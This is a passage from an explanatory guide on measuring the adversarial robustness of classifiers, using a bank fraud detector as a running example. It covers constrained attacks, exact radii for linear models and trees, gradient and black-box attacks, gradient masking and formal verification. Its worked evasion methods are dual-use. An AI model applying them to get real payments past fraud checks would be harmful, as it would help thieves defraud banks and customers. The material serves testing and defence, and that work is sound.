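Some changes are also harder for an attacker to make than others. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) gives each field a cost and a range of possible changes, and gives the attacker a budget. Suppose lowering the amount costs the thief 1 unit and finding an older account costs 3, with each change still limited to 0.1. With a budget of 2, he can change only the amount of his (0.8, 0.3) payment, and the tree flags every version. With a budget of 3, he can raise the account age instead, and the tree doesn't flag the payment. Because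 the same tree gives different results under different budgets, the tester should report the budget with the result.

Two of the image distances are special cases of this scheme. If every field costs 1 and can take any value, the budget is an L0 limit. If every field has the same small range and the budget is large enough to change them all, the scheme gives an L∞ limit.

Writing the rules down takes time and knowledge of the field. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that learns them from the data and counts only successes that obey them. On three datasets, it achieved more such successes than earlier attacks, with less effort from the attacker. But if no past customer made a certain kind of payment, the method may treat such payments as impossible, and the test will leave out something a thief could do.

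### How realistic rules change the result

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues attacked five neural networks that detect phishing web addresses. They counted an attack as failed if it produced an impossible address. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Network | No attack, or an attack that ignores the rules | Older attack that follows the rules | Newer attack that follows the rules |
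|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 |
| STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 |

The attack that ignores the rules changed none of the scores, which made every network look safe. A buyer relying on those results would have chosen RLN, which has the highest score in that attack's column but the second lowest in the last column. The older attack follows the rules too but still achieved little, so much of the drop under the newer attack comes from its better search.

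An attack that ignores the rules can produce impossible records. If testers count these records as failed attacks, as they did here, the model looks more robust than it is. If they count them as successes, the model looks weaker than it is, and the bank may spend money defending against payments that nobody can make.

The larger *TabularBench* study covered more than 200 models and five tasks. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that follow them. Ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of robustness. On a credit-scoring task, its correlation with robust accuracy was only 0.15, but it was 0.76 among models whose training included adversarial examples.

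These studies still use an L2 limit on the size of the change. Researchers have proposed alternatives that better reflect what people would notice, but according to Simonetto and colleagues, nobody has checked them against human judgement. For the thief's payment, cost is probably a better guide than distance, because he only has to be able to afford the change and doesn't need it to go unnoticed.

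### Natural change

Inputs also change when nobody is attacking. Payment records contain random errors (noise), inflation slowly raises the amounts (drift), and the bank may start serving students, who spend differently from its older customers (a new population). *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) divides robustness into security, where there is an attacker, and reliability, where there is none.

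To test how a model handles natural change, ETSI suggests comparing its performance on the original data with its performance on another related dataset or on artificially altered data. The bank could measure accuracy on last year's payments, then again with every amount raised by 5%. This gives an average over payments customers might plausibly make, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst version of each payment.

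A model that is robust to attack is also robust to small amounts of random noise. If no change of up to 0.1 to an input alters the model's answer, random errors of up to 0.1 cannot alter it either. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of research on neural networks, reports the more general result that improving robustness to attack provably improves robustness to random noise.

The reverse doesn't hold, because random changes tend to cancel out. Suppose a score is the average of 100 inputs. An attacker who lowers each input by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1. If each input instead goes up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically moves by only about 0.01. A detector can therefore withstand noise and still fail against a thief who makes deliberate changes of the same size.

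The evidence is mixed on whether robustness to attack carries over to drift and new populations. The survey found that it can be a proxy for robustness to some common kinds of image damage, but not to every natural change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared artificially altered images with images that differ naturally, such as those from a new source, and found that robustness to one often behaved differently from robustness to the other. Resistance to attack helped in some cases, particularly where the model had to give consistent answers to similar-looking images. Training on more data helped across the natural changes.

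Both papers date from 2020 and mainly concern images, so they don't establish how a fraud detector would behave. But there are good reasons to test robustness to perturbations and robustness to drift separately. Inflation could eventually move every amount by 0.2, which is outside a perturbation set that only allows changes up to 0.1. Drift can also change the right answer. If honest customers start making large payments from new accounts, those payments are no longer a sign of fraud, and a detector that keeps flagging them is wrong even though its output is stable.

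### Robustness on neighbouring inputs

Robust accuracy also depends on which inputs happen to be in the test set. Suppose it contains a fraud with an amount of 0.8 and an age of 0.2. The thief can raise the age to 0.3 at most, so the tree flags every version. If the test set had instead contained a similar fraud with an age of 0.26, the thief could have raised the age to 0.36, and the tree would have missed the fraud.

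Calzavara and colleagues proposed a measure called resilience to deal with this. A model is resilient on a test input if it meets two conditions:

1. It answers the input correctly, and no allowed attack changes the answer.
2. For every neighbouring input within a chosen distance, no allowed attack changes the model's answer.

The second condition does not require the answers to be correct, because nobody has labelled the neighbours. Resilience, the share of test inputs that meet both conditions, cannot exceed robust accuracy. In the example, the payment with an age of 0.2 counts towards robust accuracy, but if neighbours can differ by up to 0.06, it does not count towards resilience.

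Nobody can test every neighbour individually, so the researchers used the model itself to calculate the regions where an attack might change its answer. They then checked whether each test input's neighbourhood overlapped any of these regions. For large payments, the example tree has such a region between ages of about 0.25 and 0.45, which is 0.1 either side of its threshold. For ensembles, the calculation can mark safe areas as dangerous, so it gives a lower bound on resilience.

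They first checked whether the problem occurs in practice, using small ensembles of trees and three public datasets, two of them medical and one about RNA. The attacker could change one field by a set amount. They made 100 alternative versions of each test set by replacing every input with a random neighbour, and kept only those on which accuracy stayed roughly the same. With the largest neighbourhoods, robust accuracy typically varied by 0.04 to 0.07 between the best and worst versions, compared with about 0.01 to 0.04 for ordinary accuracy. On the breast-cancer data, the robust accuracy of an ordinary ensemble ranged from 0.904 to 0.956, so the choice of test set could have raised the measured value by about five percentage points.

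They then compared robust accuracy with resilience. The gap was often around 0.06, but the largest was much wider and changed which model looked better. These are the results for two single trees on the breast-cancer data, each with up to five questions between the input and the answer:

| Tree | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
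| Training designed to resist attack | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 |

The specially trained tree is better on robust accuracy but clearly worse on resilience. Robust accuracy was also 0.793 when the researchers took the worst neighbours from their random samples and checked them exactly, so the low figure does not come from an overcautious calculation. However, the datasets and models were small, and the ranking did not reverse on the diabetes data, where the specially trained models were more resilient than the ordinary ones.

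Resilience sometimes duplicates robust accuracy. If the attacker can change every field by up to 0.1 and neighbours differ by up to 0.06, resilience is by definition equal to robust accuracy with a limit of 0.16, so the tester could use a larger perturbation set instead. Resilience is more useful when an attacker can change only a few fields while ordinary payments vary in all of them, as in these experiments. The tester then has to choose the neighbourhood's size, preferably from data on how much similar payments differ, because a large enough neighbourhood would make almost any detector fail.

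## Testing linear models and single decision trees

Linear models and single decision trees are simple enough that testers can calculate the robustness radius of every input exactly, and therefore the robust accuracy, without running any attacks. When testers can only attack a model or try to prove it safe, they may get a range for robust accuracy instead, such as the 70% to 88% in the example of 100 known frauds.

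### Linear models

A linear model's score is w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and the constant b moves the threshold to zero. Suppose a new detector has weights w = (3, −2) for amount and age, and b = −0.5. It flags a payment if the score is above zero. The thief's payment of (0.8, 0.3) scores 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the detector flags it.

Now suppose the thief can change each value by at most ε. To lower the score as much as possible, he lowers every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change takes ε × |wᵢ| off the score, so the total drop is ε × Σ|wᵢ|. The payment gets through once the drop equals the original score. The same argument works in reverse for honest payments, which have negative scores, so in general:

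radius(x) = |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|

For the thief's payment, the radius is 1.3 / (3 + 2) = 0.26. Lowering the amount by 0.26 to 0.54 and raising the age by 0.26 to 0.56 brings the score to 1.62 − 1.12 − 0.5 = 0, and the detector no longer flags the payment. A thief who can change each feature by at most 0.1 can't avoid being flagged.

The score alone doesn't show how robust the answer is. Doubling the two weights and b would double the score to 2.6 but leave the boundary and the radius unchanged.

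Robust accuracy is just as easy to calculate. If the thief can change each field by up to 0.1, he can lower any score by at most 0.5, so the detector still catches exactly those frauds that score above 0.5. If each field has its own limit εᵢ, the largest drop is Σ|wᵢ|εᵢ. For example, if he could change the amount by 0.1 and the age by 0.5, he could lower the score by 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, just enough to succeed. If some fields depend on others, the worst-case payment in the calculation may be impossible, and the formula then gives a lower bound on the radius.

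An exact radius can still be small, especially when a model has many inputs. With 100 inputs, weights of 1 or −1 and a score of 2, the radius is only 0.02. Attackers can also find the worst change easily. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by ε in the direction that most increases the model's error. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, note that this method finds the most damaging change for logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability, but only approximates it for a neural network.

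An attacker also doesn't need the real weights. Papernot and colleagues trained five logistic regression models on separate sets of handwritten digits and crafted adversarial examples against each. More than 94% of the examples made for one model also fooled the others, although the attack could make a large change to each pixel, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Single decision trees

Suppose another detector is a tree that checks the amount first and flags a payment if the amount is above 0.6 and the age is below 0.4. Each leaf, an end point that holds an answer, covers a box of inputs.

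| Amount | Age | Answer | Smallest change that moves (0.8, 0.3) into the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or below | Any | Honest | 0.2 |
| Above 0.6 | 0.4 or above | Honest | 0.1 |
| Above 0.6 | Below 0.4 | Fraud | Already inside |

The thief can reach an honest box by lowering the amount by 0.2 or raising the age by 0.1. The radius is the smaller of these two changes, 0.1.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, set out the general calculation:

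1. Start with a box that covers every possible input, and follow the tree down from the top. Each threshold cuts the current box in two, until every leaf has its own box.
2. For each leaf with a different answer, work out how far each value must move to enter the box. A value already within the box's range needs no change.
3. Take the largest of these moves as the L∞ distance to that box.
4. Take the smallest distance over all those boxes as the radius.

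They also showed that the time needed grows only in proportion to the tree's size. A tester with 10,000 known frauds and a tree of 1,000 leaves would need at most 10 million box checks, which a computer can do quickly. Verifying many trees together can take far longer, because the number of possible combinations of leaves grows quickly as trees are added.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method also works for other distances, such as L2. Its version adds a tiny amount to the required change when a box does not include its own edge. The thief, whose limit is exactly 0.1, succeeds because the tree passes an account with an age of exactly 0.4. If the tree flagged ages of 0.4 and below, he would need slightly more than 0.1 and would fail. The tester should check whether the software compares with "below" or "at or below",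 and how it rounds.

### Why gradient attacks miss a tree's weaknesses

A tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the thief raises the age from 0.3 to 0.39, the tree gives the same answer. The fast gradient sign method multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the payment unchanged.

A tester who ran this attack on 1,000 frauds would record no successes and might report that the robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy. But the thief only has to find an account with an age of 0.4. If an attack returns its inputs unchanged, the tester has learned nothing about the model's robustness.

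A gradient attack on a different model can still produce examples that fool a decision tree. Papernot and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a logistic regression model, changing each pixel by up to 0.25. They then gave the images to a decision tree, which misclassified 87.42% of them.

### Searching the leaves

Papernot and colleagues also devised an attack that uses the tree's structure. It starts at the leaf the input reaches, moves up to the question above and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different answer. If there is none, it moves up another level and searches again. Once it finds such a leaf, it changes the input to meet the conditions on the path to that leaf.

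For the payment (0.8, 0.3), the question just above the leaf is about age, and its other branch leads to a leaf labelled honest. The attack raises the age to 0.4, the smallest change that works.

For a payment of (0.62, 0.1), the attack would again go to the age question and raise the age by 0.3, although lowering the amount by only 0.02 would also work. The attack finds a leaf that is close in the tree but may not be the closest in distance. It usually changes few fields, so it reasonably imitates a thief who can change only one or two things, but the size of its changes can greatly overstate the radius.

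In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared the leaf search with a slower method that finds the smallest successful change. They used three small datasets, with every field scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over test examples that the trees classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Exact radius | Change found by leaf search |
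|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Ordinary | 0.942 | 0.173 | 0.368 |
| Breast cancer | Robust | 0.948 | 0.463 | 0.501 |
| Diabetes | Ordinary | 0.747 | 0.060 | 0.206 |
| Diabetes | Robust | 0.688 | 0.203 | 0.397 |
| Ionosphere | Ordinary | 0.929 | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| Ionosphere | Robust | 0.986 | 0.358 | 0.408 |

On the diabetes data, the leaf search estimated the ordinary tree's average radius at 0.206, more than three times the true figure and about equal to the robust tree's true average. Since the exact calculation is fast for a single tree, there is little reason to use the leaf search as the main test.

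### Training trees to resist attack

The ordinary trees in the table were fragile. On the diabetes data, changing each field by 6% of its range was enough, on average, to overturn a correct answer. Robust training roughly tripled the average radius but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. Accuracy rose on the other two datasets, but the test sets were small, and the improvement on the breast-cancer data was only one extra correct answer.

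Ordinary training builds a tree one question at a time, choosing the field and threshold that best separate the classes. Chen and colleagues score each threshold as if an attacker had already moved nearby training examples across it to do the most harm. In their ten-point example, ordinary training would choose a threshold that classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can move all ten to the wrong side. Their robust training would choose a threshold that classifies only seven correctly but still gets seven right under any allowed change.

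*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, a more flexible method for this kind of training. The user can set a separate limit on how far each field can change in each direction, and can assume that only malicious examples change. This suits the bank, because honest customers have no reason to disguise their payments as fraud.

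The researchers tested trees that reach an answer after at most four questions. They used 14 datasets and let the attacker change every field by up to 0.1. Accuracy under attack averaged about 56% for ordinary trees and 77% for GROOT trees. On a spam dataset, the figures were 34% and 87%. Robust training made no difference on two datasets. The researchers think this is because the useful fields had values that were already more than 0.1 apart.

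These methods fix each question before choosing the next, so they could miss a better tree. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) instead used an optimisation program to choose all the questions together. The program searches for the tree with the fewest errors, counting an error for a training example if any leaf the attacker could reach gives the wrong answer. On six of eight datasets, it found the best possible tree with up to two questions on each path and proved that it was the best. The earlier methods were close to optimal, so the bank would probably lose little by using one of these faster methods.

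The same paper gives an upper limit on robust accuracy for any model. Suppose the data contain a fraud at (0.8, 0.3) and an honest payment at (0.7, 0.45), and both can move by 0.1. Either could become (0.75, 0.38), so no detector can classify every version of both correctly. If 1,000 payments contain 60 such pairs, with no payment in more than one pair, any detector will make at least 60 errors under attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 94%. This limit covers frauds and honest payments together, so a detector could still reach the bank's 95% mark on frauds alone, but perhaps only by blocking too many honest customers.

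*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) looked for the size of change at which attacks overturn 10% of a model's correct answers. On three larger or more complex datasets, including one on payment fraud, this size seemed to shrink as the trees in ordinary random forests got deeper. Deeper trees may therefore be more fragile, though the evidence for single trees is indirect because the experiment used forests of 5 to 125 trees. The 10% rule is useful for comparing training methods, but the bank should base its limit on what a thief can change, because the 10% rule would give a fragile model an easier test.

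### Are readable models safer?

People can read a small tree or a short list of weights, but that doesn't make these models safer. Chen and colleagues warned against assuming that it does for trees, and the results for ordinary trees support them. Making a model readable doesn't change its radius. The example tree has a radius of 0.1 for the thief's payment whether the bank publishes the tree or keeps it secret.

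Readability does help a reviewer. Anyone who reads the example tree can see that it never flags an account with an age of 0.4 or more, and can ask how hard it is for a thief to get such an account. The reviewer needs no test data for this and may notice a weakness that doesn't appear in past frauds.

But a thief who gets hold of the tree learns the same thing, and knows exactly which threshold to cross. He can read from a linear model's weights which field lowers the score most per unit of change. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection, because he may be able to find the threshold by sending payments.

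The stronger argument for simple models is that testers can prove properties of them. Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game Pong and then extracted a decision tree from it to choose the moves. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) reports that Bastani and colleagues could verify properties of the tree within seconds, using a general-purpose solver for logical constraints. The tree was much easier to verify than the network.

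A proof about the tree applies to the network only where the two behave identically, so it is safer to play the game with the tree itself. A tree can also be easy to verify and still perform badly, as with the ordinary spam tree, whose accuracy under attack is 34% by an exact check.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also doubt that single trees are good enough for harder tasks, because trees tend to fit their training data too closely and do worse on new data. A bank considering replacing a neural network with a tree should therefore check both how many ordinary frauds the tree would miss and how easily a thief could evade it.

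## Testing neural networks

A tester can calculate a single tree's robustness radius exactly by working through every leaf. A neural network has no leaves to work through, so the tester has to search for input changes that cause a wrong output and, separately, try to prove that there are none.

A very small network is enough to show how both work. It has two neurons and flags a payment if this score is above zero:

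score = 2 × max(0, amount − age) + max(0, amount + age − 1) − 0.5

For the thief's payment of (0.8, 0.3), the neurons output 0.5 and 0.1. The score is 1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the network flags the payment.

### Attacks that use the gradient

A white-box tester can start from the gradient. For this payment, the score rises by 3 units for each unit added to the amount and falls by 1 for each unit added to the age. With a limit of 0.16 on the change to each input, the fast gradient sign method lowers the amount to 0.64 and raises the age to 0.46. The score becomes 0.36 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.04, and the payment gets through.

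This method takes a single step, so it can miss if the slope changes along the way. Suppose another network flags payments whose amount and age are far apart:

score = 2 × max(0, amount − age) + 2 × max(0, age − amount) − 0.3

A payment of (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.1. If the limit is 0.2, the single step moves it to (0.4, 0.6), which also scores 0.1, so the network still flags it. A smaller step to (0.55, 0.45) would have lowered the score to −0.1.

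Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the update as:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α × sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) )

Here J is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct answer y, and α is the step size. Clip brings any value beyond the limit ε back to the edge of the perturbation set.

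The tester has to choose the step size and the number of steps. In that paper, most white-box tests used 20 steps of 0.15ε, which add up to 3ε, enough to cross the whole perturbation set and turn back. With ten steps of 0.05ε, the tester would report a result for ε after testing changes of at most ε/2. Steps that are too large can jump over a weakness, as the single step did.

PGD can also get stuck at a point where every small step weakens the attack. Testers therefore usually run it from several random starting points in the perturbation set and count an input as robust only if every run fails.

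Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took a different approach. PGD fixes the size of the change and tries to do as much damage as possible within it, while their attack looks for the smallest change δ that works. For the fraud detector, it would minimise:

‖δ‖² + c × max(0, score(x + δ))

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change, and the second is a penalty that applies while the payment is still flagged. If c is too small, the attack hardly changes the payment, and if c is too large, the change may be bigger than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest change that succeeds.

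For the example network, the smallest such change leads to (0.625, 0.375), an L2 distance of about 0.19. Moving both inputs equally would lead to (0.65, 0.45), a distance of about 0.21. On a large network, the attack may miss the smallest change, so its result is only an upper bound on the radius. When Carlini and Wagner used the attack against defensive distillation, it succeeded every time, although this training method had appeared to cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

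### Why AutoAttack combines several attacks

Each of these attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose somebody multiplies the example network's score by 1,000. As with a linear model, the boundary doesn't move, but the resulting score of 600 converts to a fraud probability that the computer rounds to 1. The usual loss and its gradient are then both zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

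Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to make such failures less likely. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- a second version with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect
- an attack that looks for the smallest successful change
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. The tester doesn't have to tune a step size, so a poor choice of step size can't accidentally make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

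The choice of attack can also greatly affect measured robustness. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), one defended network classified 86.4% of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy was 60.4% under the weakest attack in the comparison and 48.1% under AutoAttack, so a tester who ran only the weakest attack would have overstated its robustness by about 12 points.

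AutoAttack is a good default, but it is a fixed set of attacks, so a developer can tune a defence until it passes. *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, therefore invites researchers to submit results from attacks tailored to individual models.

### Attacks without access to the internals

A black-box tester cannot calculate the gradient but can estimate it from scores. For the example network, an amount of 0.81 gives a score of 0.63 and an amount of 0.79 gives 0.57. Dividing the difference of 0.06 by the distance of 0.02 gives the correct slope, 3. This takes two queries for each input, so a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values, needs 6,144 queries per step. Some methods use fewer queries by changing all the inputs at once in random directions, which gives a rougher estimate.

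Search methods don't need a gradient. Square Attack uses the model's output scores. It changes random square patches of an image and keeps a change if it makes the output worse. A boundary attack needs only the model's final answer. It starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants and moves it towards the original.

Suppose the thief knows that a payment of (0.4, 0.7) goes through. He tries the midpoint between this and his intended payment of (0.8, 0.3), and (0.6, 0.5) also goes through. The midpoint between that and his intended payment, (0.7, 0.4), is flagged. He then tries halfway between the last two, (0.65, 0.45), which scores exactly zero and goes through. With three queries, he has found a change of 0.15, which is the true L∞ radius. He was lucky with his starting point, and the search takes far longer with many inputs. Still, hiding the scores doesn't by itself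 stop an attacker.

The third approach is to train a substitute model and attack that instead. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 images of handwritten digits and asked the target model to label them. They then repeated the following steps:

1. Train the substitute on the labels collected so far.
2. Move each image a short way in the direction that most changes the substitute's output.
3. Ask the target to label the new images and add them to the training set.

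The number of images doubles each round, from 100 to 800 after three rounds. The new images tend to lie where the substitute's output is changing, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundary.

They tried this on models trained on the digits by Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services. After 800 queries, they used a logistic regression substitute to create adversarial examples. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of these, compared with about 8% of ordinary digits, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the same generous limit as in their tests on logistic regression, and Amazon's model turned out to be a logistic regression like the substitute. Even so, the attackers didn't need access to the model's internals or scores.

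A limit on queries helps less than one might expect. Papernot and colleagues cut the number of queries needed for six rounds from 6,400 to 2,000 by extending only a random selection of the images in later rounds. The success rate against Amazon's model fell only slightly, from 96.43% to 95.83%.

### How well attacks transfer between families

Attacks through a substitute model depend on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between five kinds of model, including neural networks, logistic regression and decision trees. They made adversarial examples for each kind and tested them on all five, and on an ensemble in which the five voted.

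| Model under attack | Share of transferred examples it misclassified |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |
| Ensemble of the five models | Up to 44.14% |

The ranges are wide because the result depends on which model the examples were made for. Examples made for the tree had an average total change of about 1%, compared with 11.5% for those made for the neural network and logistic regression, so the low transfer from trees may be partly due to smaller changes.

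This test doesn't establish that the neural network is the safest of the three, though it appears to be. In a separate experiment with a larger limit of 0.3, examples made for one neural network fooled others at least 49% of the time. A tester learns much less from a transferred attack that fails than from one that succeeds, because a direct attack on the same model might still work.

Attacks also transfer better when the substitute closely imitates the target. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), attackers who train a substitute on their own data depend partly on luck, whereas those who train it on the target's outputs can raise their success rate with more effort. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues, trees were harder to imitate than neural networks. Neural-network substitutes agreed with the tree on 49% to 63% of test digits, compared with 78% to 89% for another neural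 network.

### Gradient masking

Some defences make gradients useless without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. Suppose the bank rounds the amount and age to one decimal place before they reach the example network. The gradient is then zero, as it is for a decision tree, and PGD returns the payment unchanged. But the payment (0.64, 0.46) rounds to (0.6, 0.5), which scores −0.2, so the thief still succeeds.

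The tester can get around the rounding by leaving it out when calculating the gradient. The gradient of the network alone leads to the payment (0.64, 0.46), which the tester then sends through the complete system, including the rounding.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this technique and others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. For defences that randomly changed their inputs, for example, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

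They also described several warning signs that a tester can check for:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random changes fool the model where a gradient attack fails.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some inputs.

An especially useful sign of a faulty test is an attack that fails even when it is allowed to change the input in any way. Such an attack could simply replace the input with one from another class, so if it fails, it is broken. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of the checks for faulty tests, including one for a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results. But a model can pass every check and still be weak, because the checks only reveal certain faults in the test.

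Testers therefore need to adapt the attack to the defence. They have to work out how the defence affects the gradient, the loss and the search, and then design an attack that gets around it. Testing only with attacks that existed before the defence does not show whether it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. Adaptive attacks are hard to design well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences whose developers had mostly tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

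### Proving that no attack exists

However many attacks fail, another might succeed, so a guarantee requires verification. The simplest method is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. For changes of up to 0.1, the amount lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the age between 0.2 and 0.4. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The first neuron outputs at least 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.
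2. The second neuron's sum could be as low as 0.7 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.1, so its output is at least 0.
3. The score is at least 2 × 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1.

Since the score cannot fall to zero, this proves that the network flags every payment the thief can reach. Larger changes give different results:

| Limit | Lowest score from ranges | True lowest score | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | The ranges prove that no attack succeeds |
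| 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.04 | The ranges prove nothing, although no attack succeeds |
| 0.16 | −0.14 | −0.04 | An attack succeeds |

The ranges fail at 0.14 because they treat the two neurons separately. The first neuron is lowest when the age is 0.44, and the second when the age is 0.16, but no payment has both ages. In a large network, this error can build up from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

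Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. At a limit of 0.14, the first neuron's sum is always positive, so its output is simply amount − age. The second neuron's sum can have either sign, but its output is never less than the sum itself, amount + age − 1. Putting these together gives:

score ≥ 2 × (amount − age) + (amount + age − 1) − 0.5 = 3 × amount − age − 1.5

The lowest value is 3 × 0.66 − 0.44 − 1.5 = 0.04, which is above zero and proves the payment safe.

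In larger networks, straight-line bounds like this may still be too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one where a neuron's sum is positive and one where it is not. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. If a case remains unresolved, the verifier splits it again at another neuron. This method, called branch and bound, eventually gives an exact answer for networks built from such neurons, but the number of cases can double with each undecided neuron, so 20 of them can produce about a million cases.

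### Why exact proof is hard

Exact verification is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large group of other difficult problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Verifying a neural network can be as hard as solving a 3-SAT logic puzzle, because any such puzzle can be turned into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each letter becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the condition above, a neuron computes max(0, C − A − B), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per letter compute max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1), which is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1. The verifier then looks for an input that makes all these results zero. Finding one solves the puzzle, and proving that none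 exists shows that the puzzle has no solution.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks built from puzzles. The designer already knew which puzzles had solutions, so the organisers could use the networks to catch verifiers that gave wrong answers.

### What verifiers can handle

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are easier to verify. One set of problems in the competition uses 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

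The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues also report results for a deliberately simple verifier that ran PGD and then tried straight-line bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. This suggests that more elaborate methods matter most for proving safety, since an ordinary attack found most of the counterexamples.

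The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters, the fitted numbers in a model, to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier that reads 150,528 values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same maximum for the previous year. Including a large network doesn't mean that a verifier could prove much about it. The difficulty of verification also depends on the type of network. Language models use a design called the transformer and have billions of parameters. Two transformer-based image classifiers in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

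A fraud detector with a few dozen inputs and a few thousand neurons is a more realistic candidate. The competition's new problem format also lets testers include linear rules between inputs, such as the one linking open and total accounts in credit data, so they don't have to prove the detector safe for impossible records.

Time is still a serious limit. The competition report includes results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The researchers gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and it ran out of time on 2,994. Those runs alone amount to about 35 days of computing. For one pair of networks, the unresolved cases leave open which is more robust:

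| Network, with changes of up to 2/255 | Proved robust | Ran out of time | Robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |

A buyer who looked only at the proofs would choose the standard network, although the wide one may be just as robust and only harder to verify.

### Can testers trust a verifier?

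Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such result. One newcomer had 955, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

A tester can check a counterexample by running the changed input through the network, but a claim of safety is harder to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) discusses verifiers that write out a proof for a separate, more reliable program to check. Ladner and colleagues see compulsory proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, a bank could reasonably run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

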